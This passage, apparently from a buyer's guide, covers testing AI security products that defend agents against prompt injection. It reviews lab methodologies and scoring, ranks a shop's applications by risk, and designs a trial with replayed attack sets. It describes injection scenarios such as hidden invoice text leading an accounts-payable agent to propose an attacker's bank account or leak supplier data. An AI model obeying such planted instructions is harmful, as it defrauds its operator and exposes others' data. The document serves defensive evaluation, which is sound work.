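In September 2025, AMTSO (2025) reviewed a test of security products by the laboratory MRG Effitas. Among other things, AMTSO's criteria required the tester to announce the test in advance, publish a plan explaining how it selected its samples, let participating vendors check how it had configured their products, keep its logs until all disputes were over, and disclose its funding. These rules protect vendors from unfair treatment and give readers information they can check. But a laboratory could follow all of them and still use attacks that are too easy or out of date.

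The same assessment shows that a compliant test can leave results out. Trend Micro objected to the choice of product and, after the dispute phase, asked to be removed under the tester's opt-out policy. MRG Effitas dropped it from the report, which then covered seven vendors, and AMTSO confirmed the test as compliant. The standard requires a tester that offers an opt-out to honour it.

In June 2026, AMTSO's register entry for SecureIQLab's AI test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gave a start date of 4 April and a planned publication date, but no list of tested products and no compliance status. SecureIQLab advertises the methodology as "AMTSO-compliant", but at this point that can only mean that the laboratory wrote the plan to follow the standard, because AMTSO assesses how a tester ran and reported the test. Buyers can check for progress under test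 number TP193. The plan's attestation page gives TP158, apparently by mistake, since that number belongs to one of the laboratory's firewall tests.

### How the scoring treats logs

SecureIQLab gives a product 100% for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% for one it blocks without a useful log, 25% for one it logs but lets through, and 0% for one it neither blocks nor logs. The table applies these scores to four invented products, each tested against 100 attacks of equal weight.

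| Product | Blocked and logged | Blocked only | Logged only | Neither | Score | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 20 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 25% | 100 |

Product A outscores product B, even though A completely misses a fifth of the attacks and B blocks them all. Product C also blocks every attack, but its score is the same as A's. A score of 80% can mean any blocking rate from about 73% to 100%, with the lowest rate occurring when the product logs every attack it fails to block.

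It is reasonable to reward logs, since early failed attempts can reveal an attacker, as David C pointed out. A team that uses product B would never know that anyone had tried. How useful a log is depends on the application. For an agent that pays refunds, a single missed attack costs money immediately, so most buyers would probably choose B and build the missing log themselves. For an internal chatbot that can only search public documents, logging might be more useful than blocking. A buyer who gets the four counts from the laboratory can apply its own weights, which it can't do with the score alone.

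The plan leaves other parts of the scoring open. SecureIQLab will weight results by "risk impact and enterprise relevance", but it doesn't state the weights. The four outcomes apply only to attacks, and the plan has no equivalent rule for the false-positive scenarios. The laboratory will measure the delay each product adds, but none of the six categories in its separate operational score covers speed. Those categories are deployment, policy management, integration with other tools, incident response, forensics and administration. A product could therefore be slow, raise many false alarms and still score well, depending on how SecureIQLab settles these points in its final report.

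### NSS Labs' methodology

NSS Labs (2026) announced a broader programme on 28 April. It uses the term "AI Protection Systems" for the products and evaluates them in eight areas:

1. resistance to prompt injection
2. prevention of data theft
3. resilience of the system under stress
4. accuracy in enforcing policies
5. security of agents and their tool calls
6. logging and auditability
7. performance and scalability
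8. integration with different models

The fifth area makes this programme more relevant than SecureIQLab's to anyone buying protection for an agent, and the seventh should produce figures on delay. NSS Labs plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations. It doesn't give vendors full access to the test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to prepare specifically for the test.

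NSS Labs will test each product only on the features that its public documentation describes. This is fair to vendors, because no product does everything, but it makes overall scores hard to compare. If only one of two vendors documents tool calls, its product will be tested against a class of attacks that the other's won't, and it could score lower on average while protecting more. The laboratory says it isn't trying to name a single winner, so buyers should compare the results area by area and treat an untested area as a missing feature.

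Keysight, which makes test equipment, is the programme's lead partner and supports both its development and the running of the tests. When NSS Labs announced the partnership in March, the draft methodology had seven areas, and the laboratory later added an eighth, integration with different models. It then took comments from enterprises and security vendors until 15 May. It had also published a separate white paper on testing guardrails with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft, according to Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*. All three companies sell products of this kind. Vendors therefore helped to shape the advice on how to test their own products, but this isn't a reason to dismiss either document, because they know a lot about how those products fail. NSS Labs did not state in either announcement who pays for the tests.

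The laboratory's reports on other kinds of product give some idea of what to expect. In June it published a test of a Zscaler service that filters companies' internet traffic, summarised in NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026). The laboratory named the exact version, used the recommended or default configuration, and reported that the service wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate samples. Publishing counts lets readers check the percentages and notice discrepancies. For example, the summary gives a block rate of 99.05% for exploits, but its count of 311 out of 317 comes to 98.1%. NSS Labs may have weighted the exploits by severity or made an error.

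### Commissioned tests

The public programmes have yet to report, but SecureIQLab has already tested one of the eighteen candidate products, F5's AI Guardrails. F5, which sells networking and security software, hired the laboratory to run 19,679 attacks in ten categories. F5 advertises the results for five kinds of attack: 99.3% for direct prompt injection, 98.7% for excessive agency, 99% for leaks of sensitive data, 95.7% for unsafe outputs and 99.7% for harmful content and bias. The analyst firm KuppingerCole gives the composite score as 98.36% and dates the test to the first quarter of 2026. If that score is the share of attacks stopped, about 320 got through.

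F5 says it had no part in designing or running the test. That may well be true, and it answers the previous section's question about who chose the attacks. The test differs from a public one mostly in who decides whether it takes place and whether anyone hears about it.

| | F5's commissioned test | SecureIQLab's public programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | F5, as the client | SecureIQLab, which can later sell marketing rights to vendors |
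| Who selects the products? | F5 | SecureIQLab |
| Who selects the attacks? | SecureIQLab | SecureIQLab |
| Who can withhold the results? | Presumably F5, though the contract isn't public | SecureIQLab, including at a vendor's request on one of three grounds |

Suppose ten vendors commission tests and publish only scores above 95%. Every commissioned score that a buyer reads will then be above 95%, whatever the average was, and each laboratory will have done honest work. The client also tends to choose which details to advertise. KuppingerCole used F5's test as the example in a paper on how to evaluate guardrails, and its core requirements for buyers include false-positive rates and the effect on performance. F5's page on the test gives neither. (KuppingerCole takes some of its own statistics on attackers from F5, so its paper isn't a fully independent check.)

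A second test by the same laboratory shows how much results can vary. SecureIQLab tested AI Guardrails together with F5's web firewall, and F5 reports that the combination blocked 97% of attacks on language models, including 95% of prompt injections. The 5% miss rate for prompt injections is about seven times the 0.7% from the larger test. The results don't conflict, because the larger test's 99.3% is for direct injections only and the two tests used different attacks and set-ups.

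This second test included a useful comparison with the web firewall alone, which blocked only 19% of the attacks on language models. AI Guardrails clearly added protection. F5 gives a false-positive figure only for the web firewall.

Non-commissioned tests are also subject to commercial pressure. SecureIQLab pays for its public programme itself, but vendors must buy marketing rights before they can advertise their results, and those with good scores have the most reason to buy. This might tempt the laboratory to make its tests easy. Its record on other products gives some reassurance. It sells badges and reprints in the same way for its non-commissioned test of twelve cloud firewalls, yet the best and worst products scored 62 points apart, a spread that an easy test wouldn't have produced.

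An earlier test of web firewalls is less reassuring. AMTSO's register entry, *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application Firewall V4.0 Test Q1 2025* (2025), lists fifteen products, but those from F5, Fastly, Google and Radware appear only as "Not disclosed". The entry gives no reasons, and there may be innocent ones. Imperva, the only vendor that formally took part, praised the test overall but said the false-positive part should be harder, because products scored almost 98% on average. When nearly every product passes, a buyer can't use that part of the test to choose between them.

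### What a buyer can do with a laboratory result

A laboratory report is most useful for shortening the list of candidates. Differences between the laboratory's set-up and the buyer's are unlikely to reverse a gap as large as 62 points. The buyer can drop a product and save the cost of a trial if it fails most attacks of a type the buyer cares about on the vendor's recommended settings, or if it leaves no usable logs. According to SecureIQLab's *ACFW v2.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report*, the laboratory ran the firewall test on identical cloud servers with about 4,500 attacks in 59 categories. Very few buyers could do that for twelve products.

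Small differences between the top scores matter much less. If one product scores 98% and another 96%, a buyer should keep both under consideration, because a different mix of attacks or a different threshold could easily reverse their order. Liu's results also showed that rankings carry over poorly from one simulated agent to another.

Even a very good laboratory can't test the buyer's own system. SecureIQLab's applications contain synthetic documents, so the online shop can't learn from its report whether a product will mistake the shop's real order records for attacks. The laboratory doesn't have the shop's refund tool, or know how much the tool may pay out without approval. It also tests a particular version of the product. SecureIQLab's schedule had testing start on 18 May and the report come out in July, so the results would have been about two months old when published. The shop can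 ask the laboratory for the version number and the counts for each scenario, but it still has to test the current version with its own order records and refund tool.

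## Which use case should the trial cover, and what counts as passing?

The online shop runs several AI applications, and a proper trial on even one can take weeks. The shop has to pick one to test first and decide in advance what result would justify buying the security product.

The use case may not need a trial. Zeltser, who helps maintain a catalogue of products that defend AI systems, advises buyers to check whether another team already owns the capability as part of something else. He also suggests asking which of the pitched features are available now and which are still planned, since a trial can only test those available now.

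### Ranking the applications

Four questions are enough for a first ranking: who can get text in front of the model, what data the application can read, what it can do, and whether the company can undo the damage. The shop might answer them like this:

| Application | Who can feed it text? | What can it read? | What can it do? | Can the shop undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts-payable agent | Anyone who emails the invoice address | Invoices, supplier records, bank details | Draft payments, reply to suppliers, propose new bank details | Rarely, once money has left |
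| Customer-service agent | Customers and marketplace sellers | Orders and home addresses | Refund up to $500, reply to customers | Partly |
| Coding agent with no production passwords | Developers, and authors of the web pages it reads | Source code | Propose changes for a developer to review | Mostly |
| Staff handbook chatbot | Staff | The handbook | Answer questions | Yes |

The accounts-payable agent ranks first because any stranger can email it and a payment to a criminal's account is hard to recover. The coding agent would rank first if developers gave it production passwords, so the shop should redo the ranking whenever an application gets a new tool.

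Adding up points for each answer can give a misleading total, because an attacker needs both a way in and something worth doing once inside. A chatbot that holds many secrets but that no outsider can reach or influence might score as high as an agent with moderate exposure on every question, although only the agent is open to outside attack.

Individual actions need ranking too. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from four other countries, recommends classifying each agent action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Proposing new bank details, for example, needs far more protection than looking up an invoice.

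Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* is a quicker check. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to do at most two of these three things in a session: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and be able to change something or communicate externally. The accounts-payable agent does all three, which is a good reason to test it and to ask whether it needs to.

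### The AI Risk Quadrant

A company that buys its agents ready-made can compare its own ranking with a published one. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agents in ten classes, from coding tools to agents that run business processes. Each agent gets three scores, which Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* defines as follows:

- Attack surface (A, from 1 to 10) is how easily an attacker can compromise the agent. It combines ten weighted factors, such as outside data, memory and tool execution, and it rises when researchers have published a working attack on that agent.
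- Blast radius (B, from 1 to 10) is how much damage a compromised agent can do. It combines six factors: code execution, files, network access, credentials, autonomous actions and access to infrastructure.
- Defence controls (D, from 0 to 15) add up five factors worth up to three points each: input filtering, isolation, limits on actions, output filtering and monitoring.

Only 11% of the agents were "Fortified Leaders", with A of at least 5 and D of at least 7. The largest group, at 40%, were "Exposed Giants", which also had a large attack surface but weaker defences. The remaining agents had a smaller attack surface, and about two thirds of them were well defended.

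An automated AI pipeline calculated these scores from public evidence about each agent's default configuration, not from attacks on the agents. People reviewed the outputs it flagged and approved the final list. Adversa AI has little confidence in the scores for input and output filtering, which often rest on inference or the vendor's claims. On the project's home page, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Adversa AI describes the scheme as "not a substitute for your own security evaluation".

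Some of the headline numbers also mean less than they seem to. Neelou and colleagues found that 83% of claimed defences had no public evidence behind them. But as Neelou explained in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, confidential vendor documents don't count as evidence, so many of those defences may work well. The study also found that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, but this is partly a result of the scoring, because blast radius largely measures what an agent's tools can reach.

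Another finding is that 98% of the agents combine private data, untrusted content and a way to act on the outside world, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta". On that basis, the press release, Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), says that 98% "ship critically vulnerable out of the box". But the trifecta test only checks whether an agent has the three capabilities and ignores any defences. Since nearly every agent has all three, the test also doesn't help much in deciding which agent to protect first.

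The scheme has a further problem for a buyer choosing a use case. It combines the three scores into one:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score is B. A well-defended agent that could do little damage (B = 3) therefore scores 3, which Adversa AI's guide labels "High Risk". An agent with the same defences that could do enormous damage (B = 8) scores 8, or "Minimal Risk". The score is meant to reward capable agents with matching defences, but a buyer who tested the lowest-scoring agents first could start with one that could do little damage, so the three separate scores are more useful.

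Blast radius is also a poor guide to financial loss. Code execution, files and infrastructure make up half of its weight, so an agent with access to none of them can score at most 5, no matter how much money it can move.

Adversa AI leads the project, employs all three authors, and sells attack testing and runtime protection for agents. It calls the assessment independent, but it benefits when buyers conclude that most agents are poorly defended. Contributors also came from Cisco and CrowdStrike, which sell security products, and from bodies such as NIST and OWASP. Readers can check the arithmetic using the published formulas, but the choice of factors and weights is still a judgement.

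The study is more useful for the questions it raises about particular kinds of agent. Business-process agents, the class closest to the shop's accounts-payable agent, were the second-best defended, mainly because they inherit approval steps from the software around them. According to the study, those steps have a serious weakness because the agent requesting approval also selects the evidence the approver sees. The study also found that 38% of all the agents can complete an irreversible action before any monitoring could plausibly raise an alarm.

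### Why start with the riskiest application?

Testing the accounts-payable agent first covers the use case where a missed attack would cost the most. It can also save time, because if a product fails there, the shop may not need to test it anywhere else. A pass on the handbook chatbot would not show whether the product can protect the accounts-payable agent.

A single use case may not represent the rest. Invoices don't look much like customer chats, and Liu's detectors often did well on one kind of text and badly on another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that current evaluation methods for agents vary by scenario and only partly capture real conditions.

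A small second test can deal with much of this. The customer-service agent is a good candidate because both its text and its users differ from those of the first application. The shop could run 200 ordinary conversations and 40 attacks through the product, using the same version and general settings as in the first test. That is too few to rank two good products, but it would almost certainly reveal a product that blocks a quarter of customers. If the result is bad, the shop can still buy the product for accounts payable alone, or run a full second trial before paying for a company-wide licence.

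The riskiest application is the wrong choice for the trial if the company shouldn't be running it in its present form. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that follows this advice would not give an agent access to bank details. Before the trial, the shop could at least remove any powers the agent doesn't need, so that it doesn't pay to protect against a risk it could eliminate for free.

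### The accounts-payable agent

The shop's agent monitors a mailbox and reads suppliers' emails and PDF invoices. It looks up supplier records, purchase orders and past payments, then drafts a payment or a reply, but it can't release money. When a supplier changes banks, the agent can propose the new account number, and a clerk approves or rejects the change after reading the agent's summary.

Similar products are already on sale. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that turns emailed invoices into drafts and can create a record for a new supplier, which stays blocked until a person unblocks it. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* classifies creating a supplier and turning a draft into an invoice as high-risk actions that need human approval. The agent doesn't detect anomalies or match invoices to purchase orders, so its users need another way to spot suspicious invoices.

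**Threat model.** The main attacker is an outsider who can email the shop and imitate a real supplier's invoices. A more dangerous attacker has taken over a supplier's mailbox, so the messages pass every check on the sender. Neither can log in to the shop's systems or edit the agent's instructions. Both can put text in an email, in an attachment (where it may be invisible to a person), or in a field that suppliers fill in, such as a company description. They want the shop's money or information about its other suppliers. The trial leaves out dishonest employees and stolen administrator passwords, which the shop has to deal with by other means.

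Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's mailbox internal, so that employees look at invoices before forwarding them. This would stop some crude fraud, but an employee won't spot an instruction hidden in a PDF. If the shop adopts this arrangement, it should therefore include forwarded invoices in the trial.

The trial looks for three failures:

1. **A false bank account reaches the clerk.** Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent propose the attacker's account for a genuine supplier, with a summary saying that the supplier has confirmed the change. If the clerk believes it, the next payment goes to the attacker.
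2. **One supplier's data goes to another.** An email makes the agent reply with a competitor's prices or bank details.
3. **A genuine invoice gets stuck.** The product blocks an honest supplier's invoice, and the shop pays late. This could happen often, because invoices are full of instructions such as "pay this account by Friday".

The shop has to define precisely what counts as a successful attack in each case. The false bank account attack succeeds once the proposal enters the clerk's queue. The clerk might still reject the proposal, but a trial that depended on the clerk's alertness would not measure the product.

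Some fraud involves no prompt injection. A criminal using a supplier's mailbox can ask for payments to go to a new account, just as an honest supplier would. A product can't reliably tell the fraudulent request from an honest one by its text, so the shop still needs to phone the supplier on a number it already has. Microsoft notes that companies commonly make such calls to verify new suppliers and that many auditors require them. The shop can include a few of these requests in the trial, but it should report those results separately from the injection attacks.

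### Running the trial

1. Build an exact copy of the live application, but fill it with invented suppliers and dummy bank accounts, and connect it to a test mailbox and a fake payment system. The dummy data should be as untidy as the real data, with poor scans, long email threads and suppliers who write in other languages.

2. Freeze everything that could change the result: the model, the agent's prompts, and the product's version and settings. A vendor can update a hosted product without the buyer noticing, so the shop should ask for a fixed version. It should also run a few identical inputs at the beginning and end of the trial and compare the scores.

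3. Run the ordinary tasks and the attacks without the product. This baseline should include the model's own defences and any filters that the shop already pays for, because the question is what the new product adds.

4. Run the same traffic through every product several times, with blocking switched on. To compare detectors directly, the shop can also give each of them identical recorded text. The next section explains how to build and replay the attacks.

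5. Test each product on its default settings first. Then give every vendor the same tuning examples and the same amount of time, perhaps two days, and test again. Keep the two sets of scores separate.

6. Run the most promising product in shadow mode on live email, where it records its verdicts but blocks nothing. Include the end of a month, when many suppliers send their invoices.

7. Let the product block a small share of live traffic, with a clerk available to release anything it stops by mistake. Increase the share only if the results hold up.

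The result can depend heavily on the baseline, which is how many attacks succeed without the product. Suppose 30 of 100 bank-detail attacks succeed without the product and 6 succeed with it, a reduction of 80%. If the product flagged 90 of the 100, its vendor could advertise a 90% detection rate, but most of those attacks would have failed anyway. If almost no attacks succeed at the baseline, as in the commissioned test of Claude Code, the shop needs stronger attacks for the trial or a good reason to expect them later.

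The baseline also keeps the shop from blaming the product for the agent's own mistakes. If the agent completes 970 of 1,000 ordinary tasks without the product and 962 with it, the product is responsible for roughly eight of the 38 failures.

The default score estimates how the product would perform if nobody at the shop had time to adjust it, while the tuned score estimates how it would perform after adjustment. Neelou and colleagues similarly recommend scoring agents twice, because they found that the same platform's score could differ by several points between configurations. A big improvement after tuning helps the shop only if its staff can maintain the new settings once the vendor's engineers have left.

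Vendors should not see the attacks used for scoring, but they can have a description of each attack type and some separate examples for tuning. Keeping the scoring attacks hidden is difficult with a hosted product because every test sends them to the vendor's servers. The shop can randomly split its attacks into two halves with the same mix of types, using one for the default test and the other after tuning. A vendor who studied the logs from the default test would then not have seen the attacks in the final test.

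Shadow mode shows how often the product would interrupt real work, without delaying any suppliers. The shop has to switch blocking on to find out what the agent does after a block. It might try another tool, repeat the request, or abandon an invoice halfway through.

### Setting the pass marks

The shop should write down its pass marks before it sees any results. After six weeks of work, a team will be tempted to excuse a failure, especially if it likes the vendor. The head of finance should sign the document along with the security team, because finance will have to deal with the blocked invoices.

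Each limit should reflect how errors and delays would affect the shop. Suppose it receives 4,000 invoices a month and a clerk needs ten minutes to check and release a blocked one. If the product wrongly blocks 1%, the clerk spends almost seven hours a month on 40 invoices. The shop might accept that but not a 5% rate, which would take more than 33 hours. The acceptable delay depends on how long each task can wait, and a later section shows how to calculate it.

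Log quality sounds like a matter of opinion, but the shop can test it. NSS Labs' *AI security beyond the model*, the white paper it developed with F5, AWS and Microsoft, lists what an investigator needs in order to reconstruct a request:

- the original prompt and any retrieved content, with its source
- the user's identity and permissions
- the policies that the product applied, with their versions
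- the model's output and any changes the product made to it
- the final response and the actions that followed

The shop can pick ten attacks at random and give the logs to a colleague who took no part in the trial. The product passes if the colleague can work out what happened in at least nine of them, taking at most 15 minutes on each. The source of each piece of content is particularly important in these logs. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an attacker uses a procurement agent to alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit log looks legitimate because every action ran under the agent's trusted identity.

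Staff time should include reviewing alerts, releasing blocked invoices and updating rules. Help from the vendor's engineers should be counted separately, because a product that ran smoothly with two of them on call may take far more of the shop's time after the sale.

Here is an example scorecard for two invented products after tuning. The limits apply to each row separately.

| Measure | Baseline | Limit | Product A | Product B |
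|---|---|---|---|---|
| False bank accounts that reached the clerk (100 attacks) | 30 | At most 1 | **6** | 1 |
| Replies that leaked another supplier's data (100 attacks) | 20 | At most 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Legitimate tasks blocked (of 1,000) | 0 | At most 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Added delay per invoice that 95% of invoices don't exceed | None | At most 5 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Attacks reconstructed from the logs (of 10) | Not tested | At least 9 | 10 | 9 |
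| Staff time per month | None | At most 10 hours | 4 hours | 9 hours |

Product A is better on five of the six measures, so it would win under many weighted totals. But it let six false bank accounts through, and fast processing and tidy logs don't compensate for that. With hard limits, A fails and B passes. If several products pass, the shop can choose between them on price or on whichever measure matters most. If none passes, it can keep the agent and remove its ability to propose bank details.

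A hard limit has the disadvantage that a tiny difference can decide the result. A product that blocks 11 tasks in 1,000 may be no worse than one that blocks nine, and a later section explains how much of a difference could be chance. The shop can agree beforehand to retest any near miss on fresh cases, but it should not move the limit after seeing which products missed it.

### The trial agreement

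The shop needs written permission before it attacks a hosted product. Its test traffic may look like a real attack to the vendor's security team, and the same servers may process other customers' data. The agreement should name the accounts, dates and types of attack it covers, set a maximum volume, and give both sides a phone number for emergencies. The vendor can only give permission for its own systems, so the shop may need separate permission from the companies that supply the model and host the test mailbox.

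NSS Labs advises buyers to negotiate a continuing right to run red-team exercises and automated bypass tests, and treats restrictions on customer testing as a sign of an immature vendor. That judgment seems fair if a vendor refuses all testing, but a limit on test volume is reasonable when other customers share the service.

Data terms matter most in shadow mode, when the vendor receives real invoices with names and bank details. The agreement should specify what the vendor stores, where, for how long and who can read it. For comparison, Microsoft keeps prompts and responses from its payables agent for 20 days within the same geographic boundary as the customer's other data, lets its staff read them only for a support request, and doesn't use them to train models. The shop could ask for similar terms, plus deletion of all its data when the trial ends.

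The vendor may also want to use what it learns to improve its product. During the trial, it should tune only on examples the shop supplies for that purpose. This limit should cover handwritten rules as well as model training, because a rule that recognises one test invoice would distort the score just as much. After the trial, the shop might let the vendor keep the dummy attacks, perhaps in return for a discount, but the shop would then need new ones for its next test.

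Finally, the shop should get the right to publish its results, or at least to show them to its auditors, insurer and other potential buyers. It can first give the vendor two weeks to dispute errors, as SecureIQLab does, and leave out any working attack text. The same clause should require the vendor, if it advertises the trial, to publish the whole scorecard, including the default scores and any limits it missed.

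## How are recorded attacks and adversarial prompt sets built and replayed?

The shop needs a fixed list of attacks that it can send unchanged to every product. This is called a static attack set because the attacks don't change in response to the product. Attack replay means running these attacks again through the system under test.

### Three levels of replay

A tester can replay an attack in three ways:

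- **Text-only replay** sends the recorded text straight to the detector and saves the score. It is fast, and it shows whether the detector flags that text at a given threshold. It doesn't show whether the text would ever reach the detector in the live application.
- **In-place replay** puts the attack where it would really arrive, such as an email, a PDF or a supplier record, and lets the application process it as usual. It shows whether the product inspects that route and can find the attack among ordinary text. The agent makes no decisions, so the tester can't tell whether a missed attack would have done any harm.
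- **Live replay** reruns the whole session in a test copy of the application, with the agent making its own decisions. Only live replay can measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is achieved in the protected system. It is slow, and results vary from run to run.

One attack can get a different result at each level. For example, a detector might flag a hidden instruction when a tester pastes it in alone, but miss it during in-place replay because the instruction is on page six of a real invoice and the detector reads only the first two pages. In live replay, the agent might then ignore the instruction, so the attack would fail even though the product did nothing to stop it.

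Using text-only replay to drop weak products early can eliminate the wrong ones. Liu found that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data, so one built for tool outputs might do badly on an attack sent as a bare sentence and well on the same attack in an invoice. Text-only replay is more useful for finding out why a product missed an attack. If the product flags the attack alone but misses it in the invoice, its detector can recognise the attack, and the cause of the miss is the surrounding text or the way the text reached the detector.

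The shop should use in-place replay for most of its comparisons and live replay for the pass marks. Its limit on false bank accounts is based on the number of proposals that reach the clerk, which only live replay can measure.

Live replay takes less time when only the last turn is live. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which each scenario was a recorded conversation with one marked slot for the attack, usually in the last tool output. A real agent then took over for a single turn, in which it could call several tools. The recorded conversation gives every attack the same starting point, and the tester still learns whether the agent obeys the injected instructions.

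### What network security testers learned

Testers of intrusion detection systems, which look for attacks in network traffic, were replaying recorded traffic in the 1990s. According to *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Mell, Hu and colleagues, the main advantages are that the test is easy to repeat and the products don't all have to be present at the same time.

Ordinary traffic was harder to supply than the attacks themselves. Song (1999) complained on a mailing list that recordings from hacker conferences contained little besides attacks. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory instead simulated the traffic of an Air Force base for two large evaluations in 1998 and 1999. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticised the laboratory for publishing little about how it had validated this data.

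*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) showed that simulated background traffic can make a crude detector look effective. Mahoney and Chan wrote a detector so simple that it "could not possibly work". It checked one byte of each incoming connection request and raised an alarm if the byte had a value that had not appeared in training. The best version, which used part of the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, about as good as the top systems in the original evaluation. When they mixed in real traffic from a university server, it caught none. The simulated training traffic had only 29 outside addresses, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic, so an unfamiliar address in the simulation was a strong hint of an attack.

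Tests of prompt-injection detectors can have the same flaw. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) compared probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, with a baseline that used no text. The baseline used only seven numbers, such as the position in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. On a standard test built from AgentDojo, it ranked a random attack above a random benign case 91–98% of the time, nearly as often as the probes did. When the paper compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the attack, the baseline's score fell to 65–75%, while guessing would score 50%.

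### Building a set from the shop's own sessions

The shop can avoid much of this problem by using its own traffic as the background and by pairing every attack with a clean copy. Liu's study used this kind of replay on public benchmarks. For the accounts-payable agent, the procedure has six steps:

1. **Record ordinary sessions.** The shop saves the emails, attachments, tool calls and tool outputs from perhaps 300 sessions, exactly as the agent received them. The sample should include the end of a month, credit notes, bad scans and a few genuine changes of bank account.
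2. **Remove personal data.** A script replaces names, addresses and account numbers with invented ones before anything goes into storage. It must use the same replacement everywhere, because a supplier with one name in the email and another in the database will make the agent's lookup fail.
3. **Rerun the tool calls without the model.** A second script makes the recorded calls in the same order against the test database and saves each output. These are the clean outputs. The shop should do this twice and freeze anything that changes between the two runs, such as timestamps, or it will later look like the effect of an attack.
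4. **Insert attacks where outsiders control the text.** For this agent, that means emails, attachments and the fields that suppliers fill in. Each copy of a session should contain only one attack, so that every result has one possible cause.
5. **Restore the database and rerun the same calls.**
6. **Label the outputs by comparing the two runs.** An output that differs from its clean version is injected, and one that is identical is benign.

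In Step 4, an attack should appear only where it would in real life. When Liu hid attacks in product names, they appeared in catalogue lookups but not in customers' past orders, because a real shop's orders keep the name recorded at purchase. Similarly, an attack in a supplier's company description belongs in the supplier record but not in the payment history. Liu also warns that placing attacks elsewhere, such as in product reviews, could favour different detectors.

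Step 2 is the riskiest. Mell and colleagues warn that cleaning real traffic can remove so much that the result is no longer realistic. They also warn that cleaning can miss sensitive data and so release it, because nobody can check a large volume by hand. To keep the traffic realistic, replacements should match the length, language and format of the original. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber records its employees' coding agents, automatically scans the stored records for passwords and similar secrets, and gives only security staff access. The shop can check realism later in shadow mode, when the product runs on live email. If the product flags many more real invoices than cleaned ones, the cleaning probably removed something that matters.

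Real recordings may also contain attacks, so some outputs labeled "clean" may be malicious. No method finds all of them, but the shop can at least have someone review every clean output that any product flags, without telling the reviewer which product flagged it.

### Why not just search for the attack?

An output can be labeled as injected if it contains the inserted text. This method seems simpler, but it fails when the application breaks the text across lines, as Liu's AgentDojo test showed. Converting a PDF invoice can also break lines, split words with hyphens or replace unusual characters. The table shows how the two methods might label four outputs from one session. In that session, the attack arrives in an extra email with an invoice attached, and the same text is in the supplier's description.

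| Tool output | Change from the clean run | Label by comparison | Label by text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice text | Attack added, split across two lines | Injected | Benign (wrong) |
| Supplier record | Attack added on one line | Injected | Injected |
| Purchase order | None | Benign | Benign |
| Mailbox summary | Message count rose from 12 to 13 | Injected (wrong) | Benign |

Because the invoice is wrongly labeled benign, a product that correctly flags it is scored as raising a false alarm, and one that misses it gets credit for leaving a benign document alone. Comparing outputs causes a different error when an attack has harmless side effects, like the new message count. Usually, few enough outputs change that a person can review them and correct these labels.

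### Harmless cases that match the attacks

The clean run gives the shop a benign version of every attacked session. Kale and Vishwanath call this a clean twin and add two other kinds of harmless text at the same point in the conversation. One is a look-alike, a harmless notice with the attack's formatting. The other is an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. For the shop, the look-alike could be a delivery notice in the same hidden text layer of a PDF, and the ordinary instruction could ask the accounts department to quote the purchase order number.

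These cases show what a detector reacts to. Probes trained in the usual way flagged most attacks, but in applications they had been trained on, they also flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes. A later section covers how to count such errors.

Attacks can also share accidental features. In the Lincoln Laboratory data, hostile packets carried a counter one lower than in normal traffic, probably because the laboratory had generated them on a different machine. AgentDojo uses the same attacker's bank account in all its banking attacks, so a detector could learn to flag the account number. The shop should give each attack its own account, sender and PDF software, and vary these details just as much in the benign invoices.

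The finished sessions can also improve the log test from the previous section, in which a colleague reconstructs ten attacks from the product's logs. That test is too easy when all ten logs contain attacks. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a harder test of a tool that traces attacks to their source, with the logs of more than a thousand attacks hidden among five months of ordinary agent logs. The shop could mix its ten attack logs into a week of normal logs.

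### Where to get the attacks

The example scorecard used 100 attacks for each of two goals. The shop also needs a separate set of the same size for the test on default settings, so it has to find about 400 attacks. It has five main sources:

| Source | Realism | Freshness | Risk that the vendor trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own incidents | Highest | Varies | Low, unless the vendor helped to investigate |
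| Published incidents | High, but on other companies' systems | Often fixed before publication | High |
| Public benchmarks | Low to moderate | Often a year or more old | Very high |
| Red-team records | High if the agent was similar | Good for some months | Low if private |
| Generated variants | Depends on the original | New | Low for the wording, higher for the underlying trick |

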